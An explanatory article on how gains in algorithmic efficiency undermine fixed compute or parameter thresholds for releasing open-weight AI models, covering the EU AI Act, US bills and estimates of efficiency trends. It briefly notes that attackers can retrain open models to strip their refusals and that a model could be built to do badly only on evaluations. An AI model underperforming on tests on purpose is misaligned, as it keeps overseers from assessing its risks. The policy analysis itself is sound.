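# Algorithmic efficiency and fixed release thresholds for open AI models

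## What is the efficiency argument against fixed release thresholds?

A developer who publishes an AI model's weights lets anyone download, run and change the model. Some proposals for governing AI would allow this only for models below a fixed size or a fixed amount of training computation. The efficiency argument against these thresholds is that researchers keep finding ways to make models more capable without increasing their size or training computation. The models below a fixed threshold therefore grow more capable each year, and a rule meant to allow the release of modest systems ends up allowing the release of strong ones.

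### Weights, tokens and training compute

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called an architecture. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model uses its parameters to predict the next token. Training starts with arbitrary parameter values and adjusts them over billions or trillions of tokens to improve the predictions. The trained values are called weights, and the number of parameters is the model's size.

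Training compute is the total count of arithmetic operations in that process, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a quantity, like litres of fuel burned, and says nothing about speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study of how regulators use the measure, give the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. For language models there is a shortcut that avoids counting chips:

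training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The appendix to OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), explains where the six in the formula comes from. In the forward pass, each token requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter to reduce the error, takes about twice as much computation, bringing the total to six operations per parameter for each token. The formula ignores attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, because attention typically took less than 10% of the total computation in the models the paper covers. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

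Size and compute can rank the same models in opposite orders. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the training compute of several open models. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and comes to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit of 100 billion parameters would block the release of Trinity Large and allow that of Qwen3-8B, while a limit of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would do the reverse.

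### Why a regulator would want a number

A developer cannot take back weights once it has published them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain these two open models to remove their refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access. The files are also easy to copy. The smaller model is 12.8 GiB and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte, which still fits on an ordinary disk. He rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

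Lowering a threshold too late does more harm when the threshold governs release than when it governs reporting. A regulator who lowers a reporting threshold a year late can still demand reports on the models it missed, but lowering a release threshold can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

So the regulator needs a test that works before publication and leaves little room for dispute, and training compute fits well. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate it from the design and the planned data before training starts, and that a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. A developer also cannot reduce training compute with the methods of the day without getting a weaker model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that training compute combines model size and quantity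 of data in one figure, so the law needs one threshold where it might have needed two. Measured capability has few of these advantages. An evaluator needs a trained model to test, and a developer can build a model that does badly only on the tests.

Heim and Koessler, however, describe compute as a crude proxy for risk and recommend it as an initial filter to identify models for closer evaluation. A rule that uses a compute threshold alone to decide which models can be openly released relies on compute much more than they advise.

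### What an efficiency gain does to a cutoff

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. It improves through better architectures, training methods and data. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, uses the term "software progress" instead, because data may account for most of the gain.

Training a model with more compute makes it more capable. If a new method doubles efficiency, reaching the same capability takes half the compute, and the same compute produces a capability that used to take twice as much. The second effect is the basis for the idea of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date.

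A release threshold runs into both. Suppose a regulator sets the cutoff at C, and efficiency then improves by a factor of r every year. After t years:

- the effective compute of the largest permitted model is C × rᵗ, in terms of the methods of the year when the regulator set the cutoff;
- the cutoff that would admit only the original level of capability is C ÷ rᵗ.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) works through the downward reading in chips. If efficiency triples every year, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 needs only about 1,000 in 2024. At the same rate, a cutoff of 10²⁴ FLOP set in 2022 would by 2024 admit models that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the regulator chose it. (Estimates of the true rate vary a great deal, and tripling serves here only as an illustration.)

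Cheaper hardware lets more developers afford a training run of a given size, but as Heim and Koessler stress, it does not change what a run of that size produces. Falling chip prices therefore put more models into the open tier, while only algorithmic efficiency raises the limit on what those models can do.

The graph leaves out two complications that matter for low cutoffs. First, the line may shift by different factors at different scales. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If other improvements behave like that, a gain measured on the largest models overstates the gain available to small ones. Second, a small model can be trained on a larger model's outputs, which is called distillation. This reduces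 the compute needed to reach a level of capability that the larger model has already reached. Distillation doesn't by itself improve the best models, but it can still improve models below the cutoff, because a tiered scheme leaves larger closed models above it for smaller ones to learn from.

### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

According to Epoch AI, GPT-3, from 2020, used the same amount of training compute as gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, published in August 2025. OpenAI gives no FLOP total for the newer model, but its other figures are consistent with that claim. The larger open model took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, and the smaller one took almost ten times fewer. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if the chips ran at 40% of that peak, training the smaller model took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

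OpenAI used those operations differently for gpt-oss-20b, which has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion per token, about a fiftieth of GPT-3's parameter count. Solving the formula for training tokens, with GPT-3's total operations and those 3.6 billion parameters, gives about 14.5 trillion, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3.

Epoch AI reports that the newer model scores far higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. The newer model scores between 80.4% and 85.3%, depending on how long its user lets it reason before answering. To turn the difference into a rate, Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rose with pre-training compute among GPT models that do not reason at length, and inferred an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

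Compounded over the roughly five years between the models, that is a total gain of between 40-fold and 4,000-fold. In 2020 terms, gpt-oss-20b therefore has an effective compute of between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. If a regulator had set a cutoff of 5 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 because it considered models like GPT-3 safe to publish, the same cutoff would also have allowed the release of gpt-oss-20b.

This comparison covers one pair of models and one exam, and the range is very wide. The newer model also uses compute when it answers questions (inference compute), which the training total leaves out. That probably explains only a small part of the difference, since the model still reaches 80.4% on its lowest reasoning setting.

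### The argument in premises

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls rising efficiency the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. Barnett argues that a training compute threshold must be lowered if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than it allows. The argument has four premises when applied to the release of weights.

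1. A fixed number, in parameters or in FLOP, bounds the open tier.
2. The capability that developers can attain under that number rises over time.
3. What rises is general capability, and not only test scores.
4. The open tier was acceptable because of the absolute capability it admitted.

It follows that the cutoff will admit increasingly general systems, and that the original reason for accepting the open tier will no longer hold. The first three premises are enough to predict that more general systems will qualify, but the fourth is needed to make this an objection. Someone who rejects the fourth premise can accept every measurement and still see no problem.

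The argument's first premise, that the threshold is fixed, is false if the law requires the regulator to revise the figure or lets officials cover an unusually capable model below it. The European Commission does something like the latter when it defines a general-purpose model. Its indicative threshold is 10²³ FLOP, but a model below that still counts if, exceptionally, it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A threshold's effect also depends on which compute it counts. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, and not later refinements. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that the refinements that produce reasoning models cut the pre-training needed for the same performance roughly tenfold. Developers could add these refinements without moving closer to a threshold that counts only pre-training.

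Capability below a fixed threshold would stop rising if researchers ran out of improvements, or if the remaining improvements worked only at scales above the threshold. Several years without improvement in the best models below the threshold would be good evidence of either, but a single year would not. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so regulation that restricts compute may also slow algorithmic progress. A rule that governs only release would not have this effect, because developers could still train large models and keep them closed.

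Theory also gives a reason to expect small models to catch up. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models a developer with a constant budget and a rival whose compute grows 3.6-fold a year. The developer first falls behind, then closes the gap as the rival meets diminishing returns. But the budget is constant in dollars, so part of the catching up comes from cheaper chips, which buy the developer more compute. A cutoff in FLOP would block that part.

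**Is the gain general?** Developers can tune a model to do well on published tests without making it much more useful. Epoch AI's newsletter post treats this as a reason for only slightly more doubt about fast progress, on the view that models do generalise to some extent. The performance of gpt-oss-20b is very uneven. Without tools, it solves 91.7% of the problems on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition for school students. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it answers 6.7% correctly, against 16.8% for the larger gpt-oss model. OpenAI expected this, since smaller models hold less knowledge of the world, and notes that letting a model look things up tends to reduce its errors. The premise would fail outright if models below the threshold kept improving on familiar tests but not on new ones or on unfamiliar work. The SimpleQA result supports a narrower doubt, that reasoning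 improves much faster than stored knowledge at a fixed model size.

Measurements of efficiency can't show whether the regulator set the threshold to limit absolute capability. The regulator may have accepted open models because they trailed closed ones, which left defenders with the better tools. Or it may have wanted to spare universities and small firms the cost of compliance. In either case, an increase in what models under the threshold can do is not in itself an objection to the threshold.

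In another reply, Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a cutoff might need to fall. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, or if institutions adapt, a given capability will pose less risk over time, and the right cutoff could fall more slowly, stay the same or rise. Anyone who relies on this reply has to show that defences against the harm in question are improving about as fast as the models. That may be plausible for software, where defenders can use the same model to find and patch the flaws attackers would look for. It is less plausible for biological weapons, where protection requires vaccines and laboratories that take years to put in place.

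## Which rules and proposals use fixed cutoffs, and how do they treat open models?

Under most fixed cutoffs in current law, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must test, document or report on it, and may then publish the weights. The efficiency argument's first premise is that a fixed number decides which weights a developer may publish. The measures that would do this are still proposals, and they cover training and deployment in general, not just open release.

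| Rule or proposal | Cutoff | What crossing it triggers | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | 10²³ FLOP, indicative | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Open-source models escape the documentation duties |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk (in force) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | Open-source exemption ends; release stays legal |
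| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for mainly biological data | Reports to the government | No bar on release |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Safety duties, including evaluations | No separate cutoff |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (enacted) | 10²⁶ operations | Safety documents and incident reports | No separate cutoff |
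| Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (proposal) | Several compute tiers | In the upper tier, a permit before training or deployment | Release would need a permit |

### Two figures in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act sets no compute figure for that category, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines give an indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A model trained with more compute than that normally counts as general-purpose if it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission started from a passage in the Act about models with at least a billion parameters, and took 10²³ FLOP as typical for training a model of that size on a large amount of data. By the formula in the previous section, a billion-parameter model trained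 with 10²³ FLOP would use almost 17 trillion tokens, more than fifty times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. The threshold therefore reflects how developers trained small models in 2025.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, reports that an earlier working paper proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised the threshold because its examples of models below 10²³ came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not consider representative of what the law should cover.

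The provider of a general-purpose model must produce technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which reproduces the law, providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements. If they are based outside the EU, they also don't need an authorised representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data.

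For an open-weight model to be exempt, the European Commission requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. A qualifying licence may still include proportionate safety terms that bar especially dangerous uses. A developer who publishes weights under a licence that does not qualify must still provide the full documentation.

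Above the higher figure, 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classes it as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure because of its capabilities. The total includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

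An open-source licence does not exempt a provider from any of these duties. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the class, but its duties continue while the Commission decides, and the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the class. That position makes sense for open models, because people may remove their safeguards after publication.

Crossing 10²⁵ FLOP does not make publication illegal. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is an open model above that threshold (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers also apply to open developers, because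 uploading weights to a public repository counts as placing a model on the market. However, an order to withdraw a model would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

By contrast, OpenAI's larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, is on compute alone a general-purpose model without systemic risk, so the Act's evaluation duties do not apply to it. Its training took 2.1 million H100-hours, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the chips ran at the 40% of peak assumed earlier for the smaller model.

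### People who modify an open model

Publishing weights lets other people continue the training, so a law also has to define when a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility. The European Commission uses compute for this too, and someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties. If nobody outside the original company knows the training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic-risk models and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

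These amounts are large; a third of the training compute of gpt-oss-120b is about 700,000 H100-hours. The Commission expects few modifiers to reach the threshold at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It reasons that a modification of that size will probably change the model's capabilities or risks significantly. But Pistillo and colleagues note that fine-tuning and similar methods can also improve a model considerably, with far less compute than pre-training takes. Someone who retrains an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests would probably use well under a third of its training compute, and the rule would not cover them.

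### Pressure to raise the EU figure

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still lists the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulation amending the Act took effect that day. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

Several governments and experts have nevertheless called the EU threshold outdated. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to lighten the burden on their own companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) predicted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would exceed the threshold within months. The Commission had not yet committed to updating it.

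Gains in algorithmic efficiency are a reason to lower the threshold, not raise it. Both arguments can be right because they assume different purposes for the threshold. The Act aims at the most advanced models, and as developers use more compute for training, 10²⁵ FLOP becomes less selective. A regulator who wanted to keep models above a fixed level of capability from being released openly would have to lower the threshold as developers learned to reach that level with less compute.

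### American cutoffs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first compute threshold a government put into effect. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Pistillo and colleagues estimated that the higher threshold was about five times the training compute of GPT-4 and above that of every model known when they wrote.

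The order directed agencies to require developers to report their training plans, their safety measures, and the results of their attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. Cloud companies would also have had to identify certain foreign customers who trained large models. Training a model triggered the developers' duties, whether or not they published it afterwards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

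California's SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its final version added the condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The cost condition would have weakened the bill over time by raising the effective cutoff as compute got cheaper. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million when 10¹⁸ operations cost one dollar. At half that price, only runs above 2 × 10²⁶ operations would be covered. The condition was meant to spare smaller companies, and it does. But a release threshold with the same condition would loosen both as chip prices fell and as better algorithms made the models under it more capable.

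California later enacted SB 53, and New York enacted the RAISE Act. Both kept the 10²⁶-operation threshold and use it to determine which developers must publish safety documents and report incidents.

### Proposals for permits and bans

Some proposals use compute thresholds to decide which models need a permit or licence. Under the proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, as summarised by Pistillo and colleagues, developers of lower-compute models would register them in advance and run benchmark tests. Developers of higher-compute models would need an approved safety plan and a permit before training or deployment. Publishing weights is a form of deployment, so these developers presumably could not publish without a permit. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed a similar framework, in which models above a compute threshold would require notice to the government,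 evaluation and a licence before deployment.

Other proposals add a ceiling above which nobody may develop or deploy a model. They allow only narrow exceptions, such as for a multinational consortium working on safety or a training run with strong evidence that it is safe.

It matters to the efficiency argument whether a ceiling covers training or only release, because if nobody may train above the ceiling, there is no stronger model for smaller ones to learn from through distillation, while a limit on release alone still lets developers train and distill one. A permit system could have either effect, depending on whether officials grant training permits more readily than release permits.

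A draft AI law that Chinese scholars published in 2024 has a category for foundation models that reach a certain amount of compute, number of parameters or scale of use. Few other proposals mention a model's size, although size is the easiest thing to check in published weights.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that open models may warrant a lower threshold for at least some requirements, partly because other people can train them further. They report that methods applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, which indicates how much lower the threshold might be.

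Suppose a regulator wanted to ensure that no open model, even after users improved it, could match a model pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing that figure by 5 to 30 gives a cutoff for open release between about 3 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The margin needed may be smaller, because developers already apply many of these methods before release and users cannot gain from them again. The margin also covers only the methods known when the regulator sets the cutoff.

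### Why legislators chose compute

Defenders of these laws nearly always argue that compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it afterwards. Pistillo and colleagues, who include researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, add that training compute is expensive, so a high threshold falls on companies that can afford to comply. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to develop, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A threshold also lets a regulator choose roughly how many models to deal with. Only two models had passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had when their article appeared, and a regulator who had to examine all of them would have little time for the strongest.

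Sudden gains in capability are another reason to use compute thresholds. OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Regulators can't test for an ability that nobody expects, but they can look more carefully at training runs larger than any before. Some researchers dispute that such jumps are real and attribute them to the way tests score partial progress. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing scoring is often what matters, since a calculation is either right or wrong.

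*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, defends compute thresholds by comparing them with the alternatives. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would cost startups a great deal and turn up little. Regulators could instead count users or measure a model's impact, but only after deployment, which is too late to be useful for open-weight models.

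Heim and Koessler, Pistillo and colleagues, and the Transformer article all defend using compute, but only as a first filter. The article proposes that regulators first test the models above the threshold, then restrict only those whose test results justify it. A fixed release cutoff would drop this second step, at least for models below the cutoff, which anyone could publish without a test.

The argument from compliance costs also changes when the cutoff governs release. A reporting duty takes some of a large company's staff time, but a ban on publishing removes its option of an open release, while smaller developers keep that option because they can't afford to exceed the cutoff. Someone could still defend the ban as a way to protect small developers, but they would need a justification other than the expense of compliance.

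### Cohere's objection

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), an early objection from the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, argues that compute is a poor guide to capability and that capability is a poor guide to risk.

It lists three things that affect a model's risk but that a FLOP count leaves out: the training data, where people use the model, and what the developer has done to make it safe. A model that searches a historical archive is less dangerous than a similar model that summarises patients' records. Judging a model's risk by FLOPs alone would make as little sense as judging an electrical appliance by its wattage alone.

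This part of the objection is much weaker for open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can limit where customers use it and keep its safeguards in place. Once the weights are public, users decide where to use the model and can often train the safeguards away. The developer controls only the training data and the resulting capability, so capability matters more to a release decision than it does in Cohere's general argument.

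Training data can matter a great deal in specialised fields. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. When its users set it to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. Specialised models like this may need so little compute that no practical threshold would catch them. The executive order tried to address this with a lower threshold for biological data, but Cohere warns that developers could avoid it by keeping the share of biological data low. Even without further algorithmic progress, a general release cutoff in FLOP would do little to reduce this danger.

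Cohere lists small models that are more capable than much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Cohere's own Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, models with fewer than 13 billion parameters regularly matched or beat larger ones. Cohere attributes this to better data, post-training methods and architectures.

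These comparisons use parameter counts, while the laws Cohere criticises count FLOP. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders, as with Qwen3-8B and Trinity Large, so the examples are stronger evidence against a limit on size than against a limit on compute. The winning models are also newer than the ones they beat. Among models of the same generation, more compute still tends to produce more capability, and the Transformer article points out that the strongest language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute. Cohere's examples are therefore mainly evidence of change over time, which the efficiency argument depends on, but they do not show how much less compute a developer needs each year for the same result.

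## How fast is the training compute needed for a given capability falling?

Estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability is falling range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, and Barnett uses that whole range when he discusses compute thresholds. At 3× a year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take about 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. At 60×, it will take less than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, far below even the EU's 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models.

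Some of this spread is measurement error. The rest arises because the studies measure different quantities, some of which are more directly relevant to a release threshold than others.

### Two methods

Either method needs three facts about each model: its training compute, its release date and some measure of its capability.

The simpler method tracks the least compute used to reach a given capability level, such as a certain test score. A researcher lists the models that reach that level in order of release and keeps only those that used less compute than every earlier one. The researcher then plots the logarithm of their compute against release date, and the slope of the line gives the yearly rate of decline. If the first model to reach the score used 10²⁵ FLOP and the least compute used to reach it two years later is 10²³ FLOP, the requirement fell 100-fold in two years, or 10-fold a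 year.

The other method fits an equation that predicts capability from compute and date. The equation separates the effect of compute from the effect of date, and the researcher converts the effect of date into compute saved. This method uses all the models, not just those that set records, but its estimate is only as accurate as the equation.

Anson Ho, who has worked with both methods, calls them "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics" in Epoch AI's newsletter. He thinks both suffer mainly from a shortage of data, because developers often don't disclose training compute and most tests become too easy within a few years. With the equations, gains from more compute can also easily be mistaken for gains from better methods, or the reverse, because newer models tend to have both. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year.

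### Pre-training from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate, a fall of about 2.8× a year. It measures capability by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. Using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text, it found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months. The study covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models appeared, so its estimate is a historical baseline, not a current rate.

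The halving time is very uncertain. Epoch AI's web page about the study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gives a range of 5 to 14 months. The published abstract gives 2 to 22 months, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.5 to 64 each year. Anson Ho attributes the wider interval to updated data.

The equation behind the estimate is:

loss = E + A ÷ (N × q_N)^α + B ÷ (D × q_D)^β

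N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The two q terms represent how efficiently the methods available at a given time use parameters and training data. The researchers assume that both terms grow exponentially over time.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, criticises this approach using a simpler version that keeps only the data term:

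ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(D) − β_year × years

After a year of progress, a developer can reach the same loss with less data. ln(D) can fall by β_year ÷ β, so if the fitted β is too small, the estimated rate of progress is too high.

Whitfill gives a reason to doubt the fitted β. The equation assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good methods, but some have better methods than others, and laboratories decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes gains from the methods to the data and understates progress. But a laboratory with much better methods might stay ahead without scaling up, and if this is common, the equation overstates progress. In a simulation where the true rate was 45% a year, Whitfill's simplified equation gave 16.5% when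 the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The sizes of these errors depend on how much he let the laboratories differ.

Some evidence suggests that the error overstates progress. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 study's fit. Taken at face value, this difference means that the fit overstates the rate of progress ninefold, and dividing 3× a year by nine on a logarithmic scale leaves about 1.13×. Whitfill presents this as a first pass and says that the two values could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

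Anson Ho, the study's first author, calls the criticism potentially devastating. He still believes that compute requirements fall several-fold a year, because different approaches give estimates of that size and individual cases, such as the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, support this rate. At 1.13× a year, five years of progress would equal less than a doubling of compute. The difference between those two models looks much larger, although some of it comes from post-training, which the 2024 study left out.

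### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Loss is a poor measure of what people can do with a model, and a single benchmark rarely stays informative for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, reaching 50% when the two are equal. This makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65.

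They then relate capability to compute with a short equation:

C = k × log(F) + b

C is capability and F is training compute in FLOP. The slope k measures how much C rises with additional compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with exp(Δb ÷ k) times less compute.

Estimating k required models that differ only in compute. Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. With k fixed, b could be calculated for each of the other models. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

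Working within families avoids much of Whitfill's problem, since the models in a family share the same methods. However, k is estimated from only twelve models, and the results differ between families. The first Llama family implies 5× a year, Llama 2 implies 4×, and Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Extra compute appears to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so the equation attributes more of the general improvement to better methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. Across the three families, the estimates range from 1× to 50×.

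The estimate is higher, at 9× a year with a range of 3× to 40×, when it is based on the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones. This figure is more relevant to a release threshold, because the strongest model below a cutoff will come from the developer who gets the most out of limited compute, and that developer may not have the most capable model in the world.

Some of their other choices change the result less than one might expect. Including distilled models adds a fourth family, Qwen 2.5, and gives about 5×. Fitting k to all models at once gives 2.7× for the most capable models and 3.5× for the most efficient, but both are probably too low. Newer models use better methods and more compute, so fitting a slope across all models attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

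By the same numbers, capability at constant compute rises by about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. At 0.3 points a year, the best model under a fixed compute limit would improve by the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in about three and a half years.

The equation also applies the same yearly gain to small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls such equations misspecified because past progress has been greater for large runs.

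### The average developer and the best one

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) ask how much of the progress all developers share. They use 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and a single test, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They regress each model's score on its training compute, release period and developer, and attribute the remaining variation to the individual model.

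Shared progress, as measured by the effect of the release period, cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025). The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this works out to roughly 3.5× a year.

Differences between developers are much larger. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft gets about 61 times as much. Some of this difference may come from distillation, because Mertens and colleagues count the use of larger "teacher" models among a developer's own techniques. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release period, one at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th.

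The regression allows for differences between developers, which addresses part of Whitfill's criticism. It still assumes that each developer's advantage stays constant, so its estimate could be biased if a company changed its compute budget as its methods improved.

Mertens and colleagues also tracked the least compute any model needed to reach a modest score, 15% after adjusting for guessing. A model first passed that mark in January 2023. Over the rest of their data, which spans at most 26 months, the requirement fell 50-fold among ten major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small ones. Those are declines of at least 6× and 60× a year, respectively.

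On one test, over roughly the same years, the training compute needed for a given score therefore fell by about 3.5×, 6× or 60× a year, depending on whether one tracks the average developer, the most efficient large developer or the most efficient developer of any size. A fixed release threshold has to work even for the most efficient developer of any size. But the 60× figure depends on whichever single model used the least compute, and the score is low enough that a model might reach it through well-chosen training data without much general ability.

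### The cheapest model at each level

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher combined Epoch AI's training compute figures with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He then drew a line through the record-setting models released from 2023 to 2025 at each of twelve capability levels.

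The median slope is 16× a year. Scher also calculated an average that gives more weight to the levels he trusted more, which is 57×, and he rounds it to 60×. Only three of the twelve levels show a fall of less than 10× a year. With only the compute estimates that Epoch AI rates as confident, the median is 13× and the weighted average is 47×.

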